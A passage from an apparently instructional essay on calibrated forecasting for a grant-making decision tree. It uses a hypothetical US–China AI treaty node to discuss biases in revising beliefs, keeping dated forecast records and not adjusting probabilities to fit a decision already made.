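The two ratios multiply to 1.2, which would move node B from 0.10 to 0.12. Nobody can make distinctions that fine five years ahead, so the funder leaves 0.10 in the tree. But the funder still records the 1.2, because five pieces of news of that size would multiply the odds by 2.5, and a funder who rounded each of them away would miss that change.

### Reacting too little and too much

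Experiments have found both errors. *Conservatism in Human Information Processing* (Edwards, 1968) describes asking people to imagine two bags of poker chips, one 70% red and the other 70% blue. Somebody draws 12 chips from one bag, putting each back, and gets eight red and four blue. Most people put the chance that it is the mostly red bag at 70 to 80%, but Bayes' rule gives 97%.

Kahneman and Tversky found the opposite in *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told some people that a group consisted of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told others the reverse. After reading a short description of one member, people in both conditions gave nearly the same probability that he was an engineer. They largely ignored the starting odds, which differed between the conditions by a factor of more than five.

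In *The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence*, Griffin and Tversky (1992) offered an explanation that fits both results. People respond to how striking evidence is and pay too little attention to how reliable it is. Three heads in three spins of a coin and ten heads in 17 spins can be equally good evidence that it favours heads, but people find the three heads more convincing. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2025) found in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* that people revise their beliefs too much on weak evidence and too little on strong evidence.

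These were mostly artificial tasks with known probabilities, but the pattern suggests how the funder could go wrong at node B. The funder might give too much weight to two presidents hugging at an airport, which is striking but very weak evidence. It might also give too little weight to a dull technical paper in which both governments define what an inspector may examine, even though that would be much stronger evidence.

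In the IARPA forecasting tournament, people who revised more often tended to be more accurate. *Small Steps to Accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) adds that forecasters who made small revisions also tended to be more accurate, though a forecaster whose first estimate is good has less to correct. A sudden event, such as a signed draft, should still produce a large revision.

### A record for each node

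People often misremember their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited Beijing and Moscow in 1972, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people how likely various results were, and later asked them to recall their answers. For results they believed had happened, people tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually gave (*I Knew It Would Happen*, 1975). A funder who relies on memory will therefore think its forecasts were better than they were.

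A record made at the time prevents this, and half a page per node is enough. For node B it could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Wording | The US and Chinese governments sign a text that limits AI development and provides for inspection, by 31 December 2031, given event A. A named treaty lawyer decides. |
| Date of estimate | 4 December 2026 |
| Base rate | 0.125: one success in the eight five-year periods that Washington and Moscow began without such a treaty |
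| Estimate and range | 0.10, with advisers from 0.04 to 0.14 |
| Reasons | Developers can copy software unseen, which makes inspection harder than for missiles. Event A could alarm both governments. |
| Dissent | Adviser 1 says 0.04 and doubts that either government would let inspectors into its laboratories. |
| News considered | AI dialogue, ratio 1.5. US opposition to regulation and new chip limits, ratio 0.8. |
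| Review if | Either government leaves the dialogue, or they publish a draft text with limits. Otherwise on 1 June 2027. |

The list of news stops the funder from counting the dialogue again when another newspaper writes about it. A panel that has settled on a number can easily leave out the entry for dissent, but a later reader can use it to see where to look first if the 0.10 proves to be a poor estimate.

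An event should trigger a review only if it could plausibly change the choice. Until the funder commits the money, that mainly means bad news with a ratio below about 0.64, such as a collapse of the talks. A summit that produces no text on AI wouldn't be a reason to reopen the estimate, even if it made headlines. The Korea Times expected another summit within days of its report. The fixed review date in June is there to catch slow changes that never make headlines.

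### Numbers fitted to a decision

A funder who has already decided can easily adjust the tree's numbers to support the decision. Changing the probabilities from 0.5, 0.10 and 0.6 to 0.43, 0.087 and 0.52 brings the joint probability just below 0.02 and turns the grant into a loss. Each change is only about 13%, and the funder could defend any of them. A funder who wants to make the grant can just as easily raise the estimated payoff.

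Planners of large projects have a long record of errors that favour their plans. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl (2002), in *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects*, examined 258 transport projects and found that planners had underestimated the cost of about nine in ten. Actual costs were on average 28% higher than estimated. They concluded that deliberate misrepresentation explained this best, reasoning that honest errors should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as planners gain experience. Sincere optimism would also push estimates in one direction, so the pattern alone can't prove that anybody lied, but the remedy is much the same either way.

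The funder already withholds the break-even figure from its advisers. It can go further by asking for the probabilities before anyone sets the payoffs, and by having different people supply the two. The people who set the payoffs shouldn't see the probabilities either, or they could adjust the 50 units instead. Everyone then dates their figures and gives them to someone with no stake in the grant, who multiplies them.

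Medicine provides some indirect evidence that committing in advance helps. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, looked at large trials of treatments and supplements for heart disease. Among trials published before 2000, 17 of 30 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome. After 2000, when researchers had to register that outcome before starting, 2 of 25 did. The trials may also have changed in other ways, and nobody has run a comparable test on decision trees.

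The funder will sometimes find a real mistake after seeing the result, as it did when it learned that adviser 5 had misread the question. It should correct the mistake and record the old figure and the reason for the change. If every correction made after the calculation moves the result towards the choice the director preferred, the corrections need as much scrutiny as the original numbers. It also helps to check welcome results for mistakes as carefully as unwelcome ones.

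A director may have a good reason, such as keeping a skilled team together, to make a grant with an expected value of −0.2 units in the tree. The director should record that reason and leave the probabilities unchanged, so that the next person who needs a probability for node B can still use the one in the tree.
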